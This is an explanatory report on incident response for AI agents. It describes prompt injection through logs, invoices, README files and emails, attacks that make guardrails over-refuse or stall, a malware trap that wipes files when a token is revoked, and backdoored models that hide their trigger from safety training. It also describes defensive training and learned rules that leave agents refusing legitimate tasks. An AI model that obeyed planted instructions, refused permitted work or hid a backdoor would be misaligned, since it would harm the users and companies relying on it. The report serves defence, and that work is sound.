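Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. Within four days of Hugging Face's disclosure, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) gave practical guidance on how to do this. Rob T. Lee, former chief of research at SANS, gives the same advice and warns that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Lee co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, which Hugging Face's team reviewed, and acknowledges an interest in promoting it.

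An untested spare model may not fit on the available machines, may not be able to read the company's logs, or may also refuse the work. The best test is a past incident that staff have already solved. If an intruder stole six credentials last year, the team can give the model that week's logs and count how many of the six it finds and how many others it wrongly lists.

Cost is an obstacle for small companies. One reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether an organisation without expensive hardware could analyse such an attack. Another replied that four small AI computers could run GLM-5.2, but gave no test results. A company that cannot afford this could arrange verified access with two providers, so it doesn't depend on one provider's guardrails.

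Even a good model may be unable to establish exactly what happened. Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because staff could not tell stray benchmark code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. A company can rebuild this way only if it has stored clean copies where neither an intruder nor an automated response can reach them.

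A rehearsal should start with the failure it is meant to cover. On a test copy of its systems, the invoice company could disable the payment agent and the analyst's ordinary account, then ask the analyst to restore both. The analyst would have to fetch the security key, sign in from the separate computer, lift the policy, issue a new token and check which invoices the bank had already paid before restarting the queue. If the analyst uses an ordinary login for any of these steps, the company has missed a dependency. The company should repeat the rehearsal after any change to its identity system, because the change may have broken the recovery route.

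Rehearsal results can also change when the company should let a tool stop an agent automatically. In the earlier example, a mistaken stop cost $2,000 and a correct one prevented $100,000 in theft, so about 2% of alarms had to be right to justify automatic stops. If rehearsals suggest that one mistaken stop in ten would lead to a lockout costing another $50,000, the average cost of a mistaken stop rises to $7,000 and the required share of correct alarms rises to about 6.5%.

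## Can an attacker set off the response on purpose?

An attacker who knows what a security tool reacts to can often set the tool off deliberately. The tool may then stop a healthy agent, block a legitimate customer or damage the company's own machines. An adversarial trigger is input or behaviour that an attacker arranges for this purpose. Researchers have built such triggers against AI guardrails in tests. Malware released in 2026 could delete a user's files when someone revoked a stolen credential.

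### Older versions of the trick

Many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, to stop attackers from guessing the right one. Anyone who knows a username can therefore lock its owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. If five failures lock an account for 30 minutes, 240 wrong guesses a day will keep it locked. Keeping 1,000 employees' accounts locked takes fewer than three guesses a second.

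Firewalls that automatically block suspicious addresses have a similar weakness. Nobody verifies the sender's address on some kinds of internet traffic, so an attacker can make an attack appear to come from a company's bank, and the firewall then cuts the company off from the bank.

Both problems have well-known remedies that make it harder for an outsider to set off the response. A login system can slow down repeated guesses instead of locking the account, and a firewall can wait to block an address until the sender has shown that it can receive replies there.

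These attacks target people's accounts and network traffic. Agents usually log in with tokens, so an outsider can't lock one out by guessing passwords, but can influence what it does. An attacker who wanted to disrupt the invoice company at the end of the month could send it forged bank details for a supplier with many unpaid invoices. If the agents accept the change, the burst of transfers to a new account sets off the playbook, which stops every payment. The alarm would be correct, but the response would cause the disruption the attacker wanted.

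### Evidence that attackers can write

Agents read text written by strangers, and a guardrail that checks an agent's actions often reads the same text. An instruction hidden in an invoice can therefore reach both the intake agent and its guardrail.

Attackers can also write parts of a company's logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives the example of file names in cloud storage. Whoever uploads or requests a file chooses the name, which appears word for word in the log. A conventional SIEM rule treats the name as a string of characters, but a language model that analyses the log might follow a name that reads like an instruction.

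In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) consider a security tool in which a language model recommends the response. In their analysis, one of the attacker's goals is to make the model act against a harmless machine or address. They call this a self-inflicted denial of service (making a system unavailable to its users). In a factory, the same mistake could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller.

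This kind of manipulation has worked in experiments. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which specially written requests left misleading entries in a system's monitoring data. The AI agents maintaining the system read these entries and compromised their own servers. Those agents did general IT work, but an agent that decides which machine to isolate would depend on similar data.

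Planted credentials can expose a hijacked agent, but attackers can abuse them in the same way. If an attacker leaves a note in a shared document that leads an otherwise uncompromised agent to try one of these credentials, the gateway will revoke that agent's access.

### Making a safeguard refuse harmless requests

An early study of the problem, *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first appeared in 2024), tested whether an attacker could make a chatbot's safeguard reject ordinary requests as unsafe. Most earlier research had looked at harmful requests that get through.

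The study considers two methods. In the first, the attacker inserts a short piece of text into a user's requests. The attacker either knows the safeguard's internal parameters or can only send it queries. In the second, the attacker poisons the examples used for fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. A variant of this second method makes the model refuse only when a request contains a chosen phrase.

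The researchers tried these attacks on general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The table gives the share of harmless requests refused when the inserted text came at the end. Llama Guard 3 is a guardrail model that anyone can download, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are OpenAI models whose parameters are secret.

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
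| Inserted text, parameters known | 98.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Inserted text, queries only | 85.1% | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | not tested | 57.4% | 2.3% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning with a trigger phrase | not tested | 77.8% | 12.5% |

In the first row, the inserted text averaged only 40 characters, and the poisoned fine-tuning used only 10 or 20 examples. Two existing defences made the inserted text less successful, but the safeguard then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of safe ones.

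The attack was much less effective against GPT-4o, where text developed against Llama Guard 3 worked only 0.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's reasoning protects it. This is doubtful because, unlike later reasoning models, GPT-4o does not work through a problem at length before answering. All of the models are also old by late-2026 standards.

The main limit is the access the attacker needs. To insert text, the attacker has to alter the template that the user's software adds to each request, for example through a software flaw or by tricking the user into installing a bad template. Someone with that access could often do more harm in other ways. An agent makes inserting text easier because it fetches strangers' text as part of its job, but the study did not test text that arrived this way. Poisoned examples would be a more serious risk for a company that retrains its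 guardrail automatically.

### Keeping a guardrail busy

An attacker can make a guardrail fail by delaying a correct verdict until it is too late. Many guardrails are now language models that reason about each of an agent's actions before allowing it. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) showed that text planted in an agent's surroundings could make such guardrails reason for far longer than usual.

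The attacker in this threat model can only put text where an agent may come across it, such as on a web page, in a code repository or in a message. The attacker cannot see the guardrail's instructions, change its settings or choose when an agent reads the text. The attack succeeds even if the guardrail eventually blocks the action, because the aim is to use up time and computing power.

The researchers developed their texts against one openly available guardrail model, then tried them on that model and seven others, including models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The guardrails produced 13 to 63 times as many tokens (units of text) as they did for harmless input. Six earlier methods of slowing down language models, tested on one of the eight guardrails, raised the number of tokens to at most 1.2 times the harmless level. Those methods give the model an unrelated problem, which a guardrail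 mostly ignores, while the new texts exploit the thoroughness that makes a guardrail useful.

The researchers then tested complete agent systems:

| Agent system | Location of the text | Measure | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Project's README file | Tokens | 25.9 times | 36.3 times |
| Team of agents | Output of a tool | Delay | 10.3 times | 106 times |
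| Team of agents | Message between agents | Delay | 8 times | 148 times |
| Team of agents | User's own instructions | Delay | 1.6 times | 3.4 times |
| Web agent | Hidden part of a web page | Delay | 27.6 times | 131 times |

The 148-fold delay came from a single check that took more than 12 minutes. The same type of attack caused an eightfold delay on average, which is a better guide to what a company might see. In the team of agents, results also varied by subject, with healthcare tasks using about 12 times as many tokens as usual and legal tasks only 1.3 times as many.

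One poisoned text can delay agents that never read it. In one test, four worker agents shared a guardrail that handled one check at a time. When one worker read the text, the others waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the whole system completed work 23% more slowly.

The coding test used a README file. Because this file introduces a software project, an agent tends to read it early and keep it in memory for the rest of the task. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the guardrail's checks would take 59 minutes per task instead of a little over two. The file also stays in the project and affects every later agent that opens it. Some of the planted texts made the guardrail rate ordinary programming steps as medium or high risk, so the same attack could cause mistaken blocks as well as delays.

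The evidence has several gaps. The web test used ten shopping tasks on a site the researchers had built. The paper describes 20 tasks for the coding agent, but its summary of results counts only three for each place where the text was hidden. The researchers could not examine the guardrails inside commercial coding agents, and several of the models were small or old. These laboratory results do not establish that anyone has used the method in a real attack.

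One guardrail resisted planted text fairly well because its developers had trained it to give short verdicts on a desktop agent's actions. The researchers could slow it down only by forcing it to keep writing after it would normally have stopped, which an outsider who can only plant text could not do.

### When the check does not finish

A company can limit how long a guardrail may take, but it then has to decide whether the system allows the action when time runs out (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed).

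Zhou and colleagues tested the web agent with a system that failed open and one that failed closed, using a 30-second limit. When the system failed open, the agent went through a checkout in 11 steps, 10 of which had no completed check, and submitted a payment that the guardrail had not reviewed. When it failed closed, it blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. The agent completed six of the ten tasks when the system failed open, three when it failed closed, and five when there was no attack. With so few tasks, these differences could be due to chance, so the counts of unreviewed and blocked actions are better evidence.

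Failing closed did not save time either. Each step took 57.5 seconds on average, compared with 35.3 seconds under attack with no limit, perhaps because the agent kept trying other actions after each block.

When a guardrail fails open, an attacker who delays it can also get past it. In the team of agents, the guardrail used up its token allowance and let through malicious content that it would normally have blocked.

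The paper's conclusion that the attacker wins whichever option the defender picks holds when one rule covers every action, but a company can set a separate rule for each kind of action. The threshold used earlier for alarms, C / (C + H), also works for unfinished checks. Here C is the loss from blocking a harmless action, and H is the loss averted by blocking a harmful one.

Suppose blocking any action costs the invoice company $20 in delay. Looking up a purchase order could do perhaps $10 of harm, so the threshold is 20/30, or 67%, and the lookup should go ahead unchecked. A transfer could lose $10,000, so the threshold is about 0.2%, and the company should hold it. These figures are invented, but the two thresholds would be far apart in most companies. An attacker who can cause timeouts will tend to cause them just before a harmful action, which is another reason to block transfers.

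The attacker can still delay the company's payments this way. But a held transfer can go out later, whereas the company may never recover a stolen one.

### A trap for defenders

In May 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used an adversarial trigger against people who respond to stolen credentials. It inserted malware called Mini Shai-Hulud into more than 170 software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers build on. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, the software company Infinum's account of its own response, lists packages from Mistral AI and TanStack among them, and also guardrails-ai, a toolkit for adding guardrails to AI applications. The infected versions carried valid signatures because the attackers had taken over the packages' publishing process.

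The malware stole cloud keys, passwords and tokens, including tokens for GitHub, where developers store code. It then installed a monitor that checked every 60 seconds whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If the token stopped working, the monitor deleted the user's home directory, which holds their own files. The monitor shut itself down after 24 hours.

For some individual developers, the malware also published the stolen data on GitHub with a message warning that revoking the token would wipe the owner's computer. This threat can help the thief even if no computer is wiped, because the token keeps working while defenders hesitate to revoke it.

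A playbook that revokes the token first would set off the trap automatically. If a SOAR platform revoked the token, the monitor would detect it within a minute, or after 30 seconds on average. An analyst on the loop would have almost no time to intervene, and issuing a new token would not help, because the monitor checks the old one. Following some early advice would have had the same effect. In May, heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* repeated the security company Socket's advice that affected developers replace all their credentials immediately.

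The trap became less predictable in August, when a related worm spread through keyv and cacheable, two widely used families of packages. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, explains that the worm's monitor ran whatever command the attackers supplied, which they could change remotely. The command could delete files, reinstall the malware or do nothing. The monitor reacted when GitHub refused its request, so a milder response than revocation, such as narrowing the token's permissions, might also trigger the command if it caused GitHub to refuse the request.

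### The safe order

Marinho recommends these steps for an infected machine:

1. Disconnect it from the network but leave it running. The monitor reacts only to a refusal from GitHub, and without a connection it gets no reply at all. Disconnecting also stops the malware from sending out more data. Switching the machine off would destroy evidence in its memory.
2. Copy the monitor's files and other evidence, since the monitor deletes its own records when it finishes.
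3. Remove the monitor and anything that could restart the malware.
4. Revoke and replace the credentials, starting with those for publishing packages, which the worm uses to spread.
5. Search the logs for anything the thief did with the stolen credentials.

Marinho advises rebuilding any machine on which the malware definitely ran, because removing the known files may not remove everything.

Infinum added a step before all of these by telling its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious programs on their own, because one well-meaning person could have set off the trap. It then scanned every company computer centrally, without disturbing any malware that might be running, and found no infected machines.

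This order has a cost, because the thief can use the stolen token from another computer while staff clean up. Let b be the probability that a trap exists, W the damage if it goes off, d the delay in minutes before revocation, and h the harm the thief does per minute. Waiting pays when

bW > dh

Suppose a trap would do $50,000 of damage and the thief does $500 of harm a minute. If a prepared script can isolate and clean the machine in 10 minutes, waiting costs $5,000 and is worthwhile when the chance of a trap is above 10%. If staff need two hours, waiting costs $60,000, which is more than the damage the trap would do. A company therefore has to prepare and rehearse these steps before an attack. It can also reduce h without touching the token, for example by suspending new software releases.

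The company does not fully control when a token is revoked either, because the service that issued it may revoke it after finding it exposed in public. This is another reason to disconnect the machine first. The machine also has to stay disconnected until the monitor is gone, or the next check will set off the trap.

Shai-Hulud 2.0, a variant from November 2025, had almost the opposite trigger. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that it tried to destroy the home directory if it could not steal credentials or find a way to send them out. Unit 42 advised victims to replace all credentials immediately, which was reasonable because this variant's trigger was not a stolen token that stopped working.

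However, disconnecting a machine at the wrong moment might have set off the 2025 variant by leaving it unable to send out what it had stolen. A playbook written for one version could therefore do harm when used against the other. Suspending a virtual machine may be safer because nothing on it can run while staff examine a copy to work out which version they are dealing with. On a physical laptop, a recent backup stored elsewhere is the best protection.

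### Wipes and stolen agent credentials

No victim appears to have publicly confirmed that revoking a token wiped a machine. Infinum had no infected machines, but it found the deletion command in the malware's code, so the May trap was real. Marinho describes no case in which the August trap went off. Grafana Labs, a confirmed victim of the TanStack attack, said in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the incident did not go beyond its GitHub environment.

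The SANS Internet Storm Center cites reports that another infected package in May carried a program for wiping Linux disks. This too shows only that attackers built such a tool, and no wipes have been confirmed. But that is weak evidence that none happened, since companies have reasons to keep such losses quiet and an individual developer might not know why files had disappeared.

Attackers have kept using the trap. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* describes it as one component of a reusable kit, and JFrog found a destructive token monitor in a later wave of infected packages. In November 2026, Pandya reported a Ruby package that could wipe files after a revocation (*Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials*).

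The monitor checked GitHub tokens taken from developers' machines, not tokens issued specifically to agents. But the malware also collected the configuration files of Anthropic's Claude tools, which can contain credentials for the services an agent uses. By September, the malware was searching 469 locations for credentials, including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

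Agents could also start the malware. Akamai reports that the attackers used a feature of Claude Code that runs commands when a session begins. In the August attack, according to Marinho, opening an infected project in a coding tool was enough to start the malware, even if nobody installed the package and even if an AI agent opened the project to investigate it. A security team that uses agents to examine an intrusion could infect its own machines this way, so it should open suspect projects only on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

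How much a wipe would destroy depends on where the agent runs. A coding agent on a developer's laptop shares the developer's home directory, so the developer would lose files too. An agent on a temporary cloud machine might lose only its unsaved work.

### Making the trigger harder to pull

Requiring a second source to confirm an alarm is a simple defence, and it also reduces ordinary mistakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions a day, the detector raised 50 false alarms and caught 95% of hijacked agents. Suppose a second source confirms 2% of the false alarms and 80% of the true ones. The company would then stop one healthy agent a day instead of 50, and about 43% of its stops would be correct instead of 2%. But it would catch only 76% of hijacked agents, because a hijacker can escape by fooling either source.

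These figures assume that the sources are independent. If the invoice company checks a supplier's new bank details by replying to the email that announced them, the attacker controls both sources. A call to the phone number already on file is much harder to fake.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests two checks. A company can compare the events its software sent with those its monitoring system received, since a mismatch may reveal tampering in transit. It can also check whether one source accounts for most of the evidence, such as 90% of a tool's reported failures. If nearly all of the payment agent's alarms involve one supplier, the company could hold that supplier's invoices and leave the agent running.

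Some checks give outsiders little influence. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends applying fixed rules to log data before it reaches a model, rather than relying on the model to ignore hidden instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, in the experiments on IT agents, cleaning the monitoring data according to its expected structure blocked the attacks without harming normal performance.

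Koutidis and colleagues also limit what the model can order. It chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and ordinary software checks the details and writes the command. In a test with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions, 36 of which correctly blocked the attacker's address. One had its target in the wrong format, so the software would have rejected it. The other four blocked an address in a case that called for disabling a user account.

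A list of permitted actions can still let the tool block a harmless address. An order to block the address of the company's bank would pass both checks, because the action is permitted and the address is valid. In the test, every action also needed a person's approval, and the researchers carried none of them out. A company could add a fixed list of addresses and accounts, such as those of its bank, that the tool may never block without approval.

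The same design puts a guardrail in front of the model to catch instructions hidden in logs. This raised the share of attacks caught from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The attacks were mostly standard harmful requests placed inside log entries, so the result does not show how well the guardrail would catch a quiet attempt to have a harmless address blocked. The guardrail also raised the typical response time from 0.3 to 14 seconds. It came from NeMo Guardrails, the toolkit that Zhou and colleagues used for the team of agents in which one check took more than 12 minutes, so a guardrail added to catch hidden instructions may be open to another kind of trigger.

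Time limits can contain that problem if the company applies them to each agent and each document. In that test, a normal check took about five seconds, so a 15-second limit would allow for harder cases and keep other agents from waiting 12 minutes. If two checks involving the same document time out, the system could set the document aside and let the agent continue with other work, so that the agent isn't restricted because of something a stranger wrote.

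Other remedies look weaker. A filter for hidden instructions rated the planted texts as almost certain not to be attacks. Zhou and colleagues also argue that a more capable guardrail would do worse because it follows the text more faithfully, but their results for web agents don't fit this claim well. The same text slowed GPT-4o-mini, a small model, by a factor of about 28 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by a factor of about 7.

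A company can defend against infected packages by waiting before it installs new versions. Infinum is considering a rule that rejects packages less than a day old. It says the community caught most of the infected versions in May within 12 to 36 hours. A 36-hour wait would cover that whole range, but it would delay urgent security fixes unless staff could make exceptions.

A company can also limit how often a tool responds. Koutidis and colleagues cap the number of actions in each cycle and make the tool wait before repeating an action against the same target. This prevents an attacker from getting hundreds of addresses blocked in a few minutes. But an attacker who knows the cap could use it up with false alarms and then begin the real theft, so alarms that arrive after the cap is reached still need to go to someone who can act on them.

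## What goes wrong when the response rewrites an agent's rules or retrains it?

A mistaken change to an agent's rules or model can affect its work for months without setting off an alarm. In one 2026 experiment, a single attack caused a defence to refuse legitimate requests that resembled the attack. Retraining can also fail to fix the original problem, because the attacker's instructions may be in the agent's memory or settings rather than its model.

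### Four kinds of change

People often use "retraining" for four different things. Suppose a forged invoice has tricked a company's payment agent. The company could write a new rule that holds every payment to a recently changed account. It could update the guardrail classifier that checks the agent's actions by training it on forged invoices, or fine-tune the agent's own model on them. It could also restore an earlier version of the rules, the classifier, the model, or the agent's memory.

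| Change | Time to take effect | Reach | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | A minute or two if a model writes it | Every agent that shares the rules | Delete the rule |
| Updated guardrail classifier | 16 to 24 hours at one vendor | Every agent or customer behind the guardrail | Reinstall the previous classifier |
| Fine-tuned agent model | Usually hours to weeks | Every agent that runs the model | Restore the old model, if somebody kept it |
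| Rollback | Minutes, if a good copy exists | Whatever the copy covers | Reinstall the later version |

Staff can read a bad rule and delete it, but they can't easily remove one bad behavior the model learned from fine-tuning and keep the rest, because fine-tuning adjusts many of the model's parameters at once. Rolling back to an earlier version is fast, but it brings back any weakness the later version had fixed.

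### How AIR turns an incident into a rule

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that handles an incident from detection to the creation of a new rule. Developers first write incident rules in nearly plain English, each naming a tool, a condition that counts as an incident and a remedy. Whenever the agent uses that tool, it checks the result to decide whether the condition holds.

In one example, a coding agent is preparing a report on a computer's configuration and copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. AIR detects this and contains the incident by having the agent delete the copy. To recover, the agent checks that no other sensitive files are exposed. AIR then ends the original task, and the agent writes a guardrail rule to prevent a repeat. From then on, AIR checks the agent's plans against this rule before the agent acts.

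The new rule in this example blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders. The rule already covers more than the incident, because system directories also contain harmless files that a configuration report might need.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three types of agent, all running OpenAI's GPT-5, and judged the outcomes by hand. Adding up their results by type gives:

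| Type of agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Incidents detected | Repeats prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 750 | 567 | 542 | 535 |
| Simulated household robot | 250 | 143 | 143 | 138 |
| Web browsing | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 |

Containment and recovery succeeded more than 90% of the time when recovery was possible, but recovery was impossible for many coding incidents, such as the deletion of a file.

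Detection took 7 to 12 seconds on average, containment and recovery 11 to 26 seconds, and writing the new rule 36 to 94 seconds. The checks also made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. The browsing agent failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for unrelated reasons, so some may have ended before a false alarm could occur. The count covers only tasks that AIR mistook for incidents, and Xiao and colleagues don't report how many harmless plans the new rules blocked. That number is more important for a system that keeps adding rules.

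In another test, AIR added or refined rules after each incident over three runs of the same 100 coding tasks. Incidents fell from 54 in the first run to 6 in the second and zero in the third. This is good evidence that the rules prevent repeat incidents, but weaker evidence that they prevent incidents in new tasks.

When GPT-5 wrote the incident rules as well, detection fell to 85% for coding and 89% for browsing. Some rules were too narrow. For example, one about putting a metal fork in a microwave would miss other dangerous objects. Others were so vague that they could flag ordinary use of a microwave. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people should check and correct rules written by a model. AIR also relies on the agent to judge its own actions, so an attacker who has hijacked the agent might influence those judgments.

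### Automated attacks followed by retraining

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle that changes the model behind the agent built into Atlas, a web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to train another model to attack the agent. The attacking model writes a hidden instruction, tests it on a simulation of the agent, and revises it based on the simulated agent's reasoning and actions.

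In one attack, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains the agent to resist attacks that currently work, and by December 2025 it had released a model trained this way to all Atlas users.

OpenAI does not say whether anyone approved the new model before release, though someone may well have. It says the agent asks users to confirm some purchases and emails, but those users are approving the agent's actions, not the new model. OpenAI also does not report whether the new model refuses harmless tasks more often.

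The Chinese security company Sangfor is clearer about where people take part. It sells a guardrail that checks messages between users and its customers' models. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report that an automated pipeline has retrained this guardrail since April 2026. Sangfor's security staff confirm each new threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. AI models then write around 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the pipeline trains and tests a new classifier. The full process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did it by hand.

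The pipeline dealt with 14 of 15 new threats between April and June. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Ming and colleagues mention a release review but do not say who carries it out. They keep the human confirmation at the start because it makes the pipeline harder to poison.

Their results also show that retraining can reduce false alarms. On a test of role-play requests, the original classifier wrongly flagged 67% of the harmless ones, and the retrained version flagged less than 2%. But the false alarm rate depended on the mix of training examples. In a test on gambling, the classifier flagged 1.5% of harmless requests with one mix and 8% with another.

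No public incident appears to have involved a security tool retraining a deployed agent without human approval. Sangfor's pipeline retrains a guardrail rather than an agent, and people confirm each threat. OpenAI did retrain an agent, but in response to attacks it found in its own tests. The danger of fully automatic retraining is therefore inferred from experiments.

### Learning the wrong lesson

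SED (Self-Evolving Defense) is an experimental system that writes security rules from incidents. After each task, a judge model decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another model writes a rule, which SED gives to the agent in later tasks.

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) attacked SED in a simulated version of the workplace chat service Slack. They planted text telling the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly flagged the incident. SED could then write a rule against membership changes in general, when it should have learned to ignore only those that come from untrusted text.

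The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people without this incident, but only 18 with it, or 26 when the researchers repeated the experiment. It still completed every unrelated task. SED also blocked all 60 later attempts at the original type of attack, so a company that tested only security would have concluded that SED was working well.

One incident was enough to cause this. The agent's success rate recovered to between 60% and 65% as it went on to handle harmless tasks, but SED never deleted the rule. At the invoice company, one forged change of bank details could lead to a rule against all such changes, leaving suppliers who really had changed banks unpaid.

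The attack works only if the agent obeys the planted text the first time. Agents running GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 ignored it, so SED had no incident to learn from. More direct attempts to corrupt SED also failed. For example, fake audit logs and similar false evidence did not fool the judge in any of ten tests.

SED can also learn a bad rule when no attacker is involved. Its judge sometimes flagged legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel or summarising a restricted channel for someone with permission to read it. These false alarms can become lasting rules. Noor and Jiang observed this but did not measure how often it happens.

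Even a low rate could matter over time. Suppose the company with 10,000 sessions and 50 false alarms a day lets each alarm write a rule, and one in ten of these rules is too broad. If each of those blocks a share s of harmless tasks, independently of the others, then n of them block

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

of harmless tasks. With s at 0.1%, the 150 bad rules from the first month would block about 14%. If every rule expired after a week, no more than 35 bad ones would be in force at once, and they would block about 3.4%.

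A bad rule can also keep the logs from recording the evidence needed to correct it. If a rule blocks every change of bank details, the logs will contain no new examples of legitimate changes for the next update to learn from. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns of this kind of loop, in which a response alters the evidence or rules that shape later updates. Some systems also make it easier to add rules than to remove them. The system in *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) keeps existing rules automatically and prompts its model only for new ones.

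Poisoned feedback can have a similar effect. *Membrane* (2026) describes a guardrail that stores past attacks alongside similar harmless requests. When an attacker who controlled the feedback supplied poisoned entries at a rate of 20%, the guardrail refused 15.4% of harmless requests, up from 10.8%. An attacker who could write directly to the memory raised that share to 32.1%. Giving unchecked entries a tenth of the usual weight brought it back to 10.8%.

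Membrane also became more cautious without an attacker. As it learned from a stream of new attacks and harmless requests, it refused more of the harmless ones in 11 of 12 tests. In the worst case, refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.1% to 17%, while the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 74% to 35%. Some companies would accept that trade-off if they knew about it.

### Refusals that spread to harmless tasks

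Fine-tuning can make the agent's model overcautious in the same way. Developers often train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that the model may also learn to refuse when it sees harmless wording from those requests. An invoice agent trained on forged letters about new bank accounts might therefore refuse genuine letters that use the same phrases.

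Training an agent against prompt injection can also stop it from finishing legitimate tasks. In an example from *RAISED* (2026), an agent has to change a password. The original model retrieves a verification code with its tools and finishes the job. After defensive training, the model stops and asks the user for the code, although it was told to complete the task without help. The training strongly discourages the model from following malicious instructions in tool outputs but gives it much less practice in following legitimate ones.

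Poisoned training data can make this worse. Zhang and colleagues needed only 10 or 20 poisoned examples to make some chatbots refuse harmless requests. Training a model on a detector's verdicts can also teach it to pass the detector's checks rather than to behave safely.

### Repairing the wrong part

Retraining the model does not help if the attacker's instructions are stored outside it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines hidden instructions that do nothing until a later event activates them. A document might cause the matching agent to save a note that one supplier's invoices need no checks. Weeks later, a forged invoice from that supplier arrives. If the company has replaced the model but kept the memory, the new model will read the same note.

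Matsuoka lists a different remedy for each place where the instructions might be:

| Location | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The model | Replace it with a known good copy |
| Memory or searchable documents | Rebuild them from records of known origin |
| Startup instructions | Restore a signed copy kept where the agent cannot change it |
| Tools, plug-ins and startup commands | Uninstall them, rebuild the software and replace every credential they could reach |
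| The current conversation | Clear it and quarantine the email or web page that carried the instructions |

The Mini Shai-Hulud malware, for example, put its startup command in Claude Code's settings. According to Matsuoka, the command ran the credential-stealing program again and looked for other projects on the machine to infect. A new version of Claude would not have removed the command.

Rolling back can fail for the same reason. If the attacker planted the note on 1 March and used it on 1 April, a backup from 20 March will contain it. Even a clean agent may pick up the note again from another agent that shares its memory. Matsuoka therefore recommends first revoking credentials and turning off synchronisation, then rebuilding each part, and finally restoring network access gradually after tests.

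Fine-tuning may not help even when the problem is in the model. Matsuoka cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In some cases, training against attacks made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so tests with similar prompts were less likely to expose the behaviour. A more specialised method has worked better in other experiments, but Matsuoka advises against treating any fine-tuning as proof that a model is free of such behaviour.

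Researchers had deliberately compromised these models. Matsuoka found no public forensic confirmation of such a backdoor in a released model, but malware has already altered agents' settings in real attacks. A company therefore has good reason to check the settings, tools and memory before it pays for retraining.

### Tests before release

A held-out test uses cases that were not used to create the change. To find excessive refusals, it must include legitimate tasks that closely resemble the attack.

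Noor and Jiang built an automatic check of this kind for SED. It looks for rules that forbid an action regardless of who requested it, and tries each new rule on eight legitimate requests written by a model. If a rule is too broad, the model that wrote the rule gets up to two chances to narrow it. Of 25 rules, 15 needed no change and nine became narrower. The last one stayed too broad, but the system kept it because it still caught the attack.

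With this check, the agent completed 88% of legitimate requests, up from 52%. A simpler method, showing the rule-writing model a similar harmless case, raised the figure to 82%. On another model, gpt-oss-120b, the simpler method did better, with 72% against 60%. In some of the remaining failures, the rule correctly allowed the request but the agent still refused it, so a company has to test the agent's behaviour as well as the wording of the rule.

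Eight requests are also too few to find most moderate problems. If a rule wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests, eight independent requests have only a 34% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance would require 59 requests. Past sessions can supply more cases. *AutoSpec* (2026) checks proposed rule changes against sessions already labelled safe or unsafe, looking for false alarms and missed attacks.

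Some benchmarks can miss overcaution in fine-tuned models. According to *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), every third-party instruction in the widely used benchmarks AgentDojo and InjecAgent is malicious, so a model can do well by ignoring them all. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes legitimate third-party instructions that the agent has to follow, such as a request for a one-time password, so an overcautious model fails.

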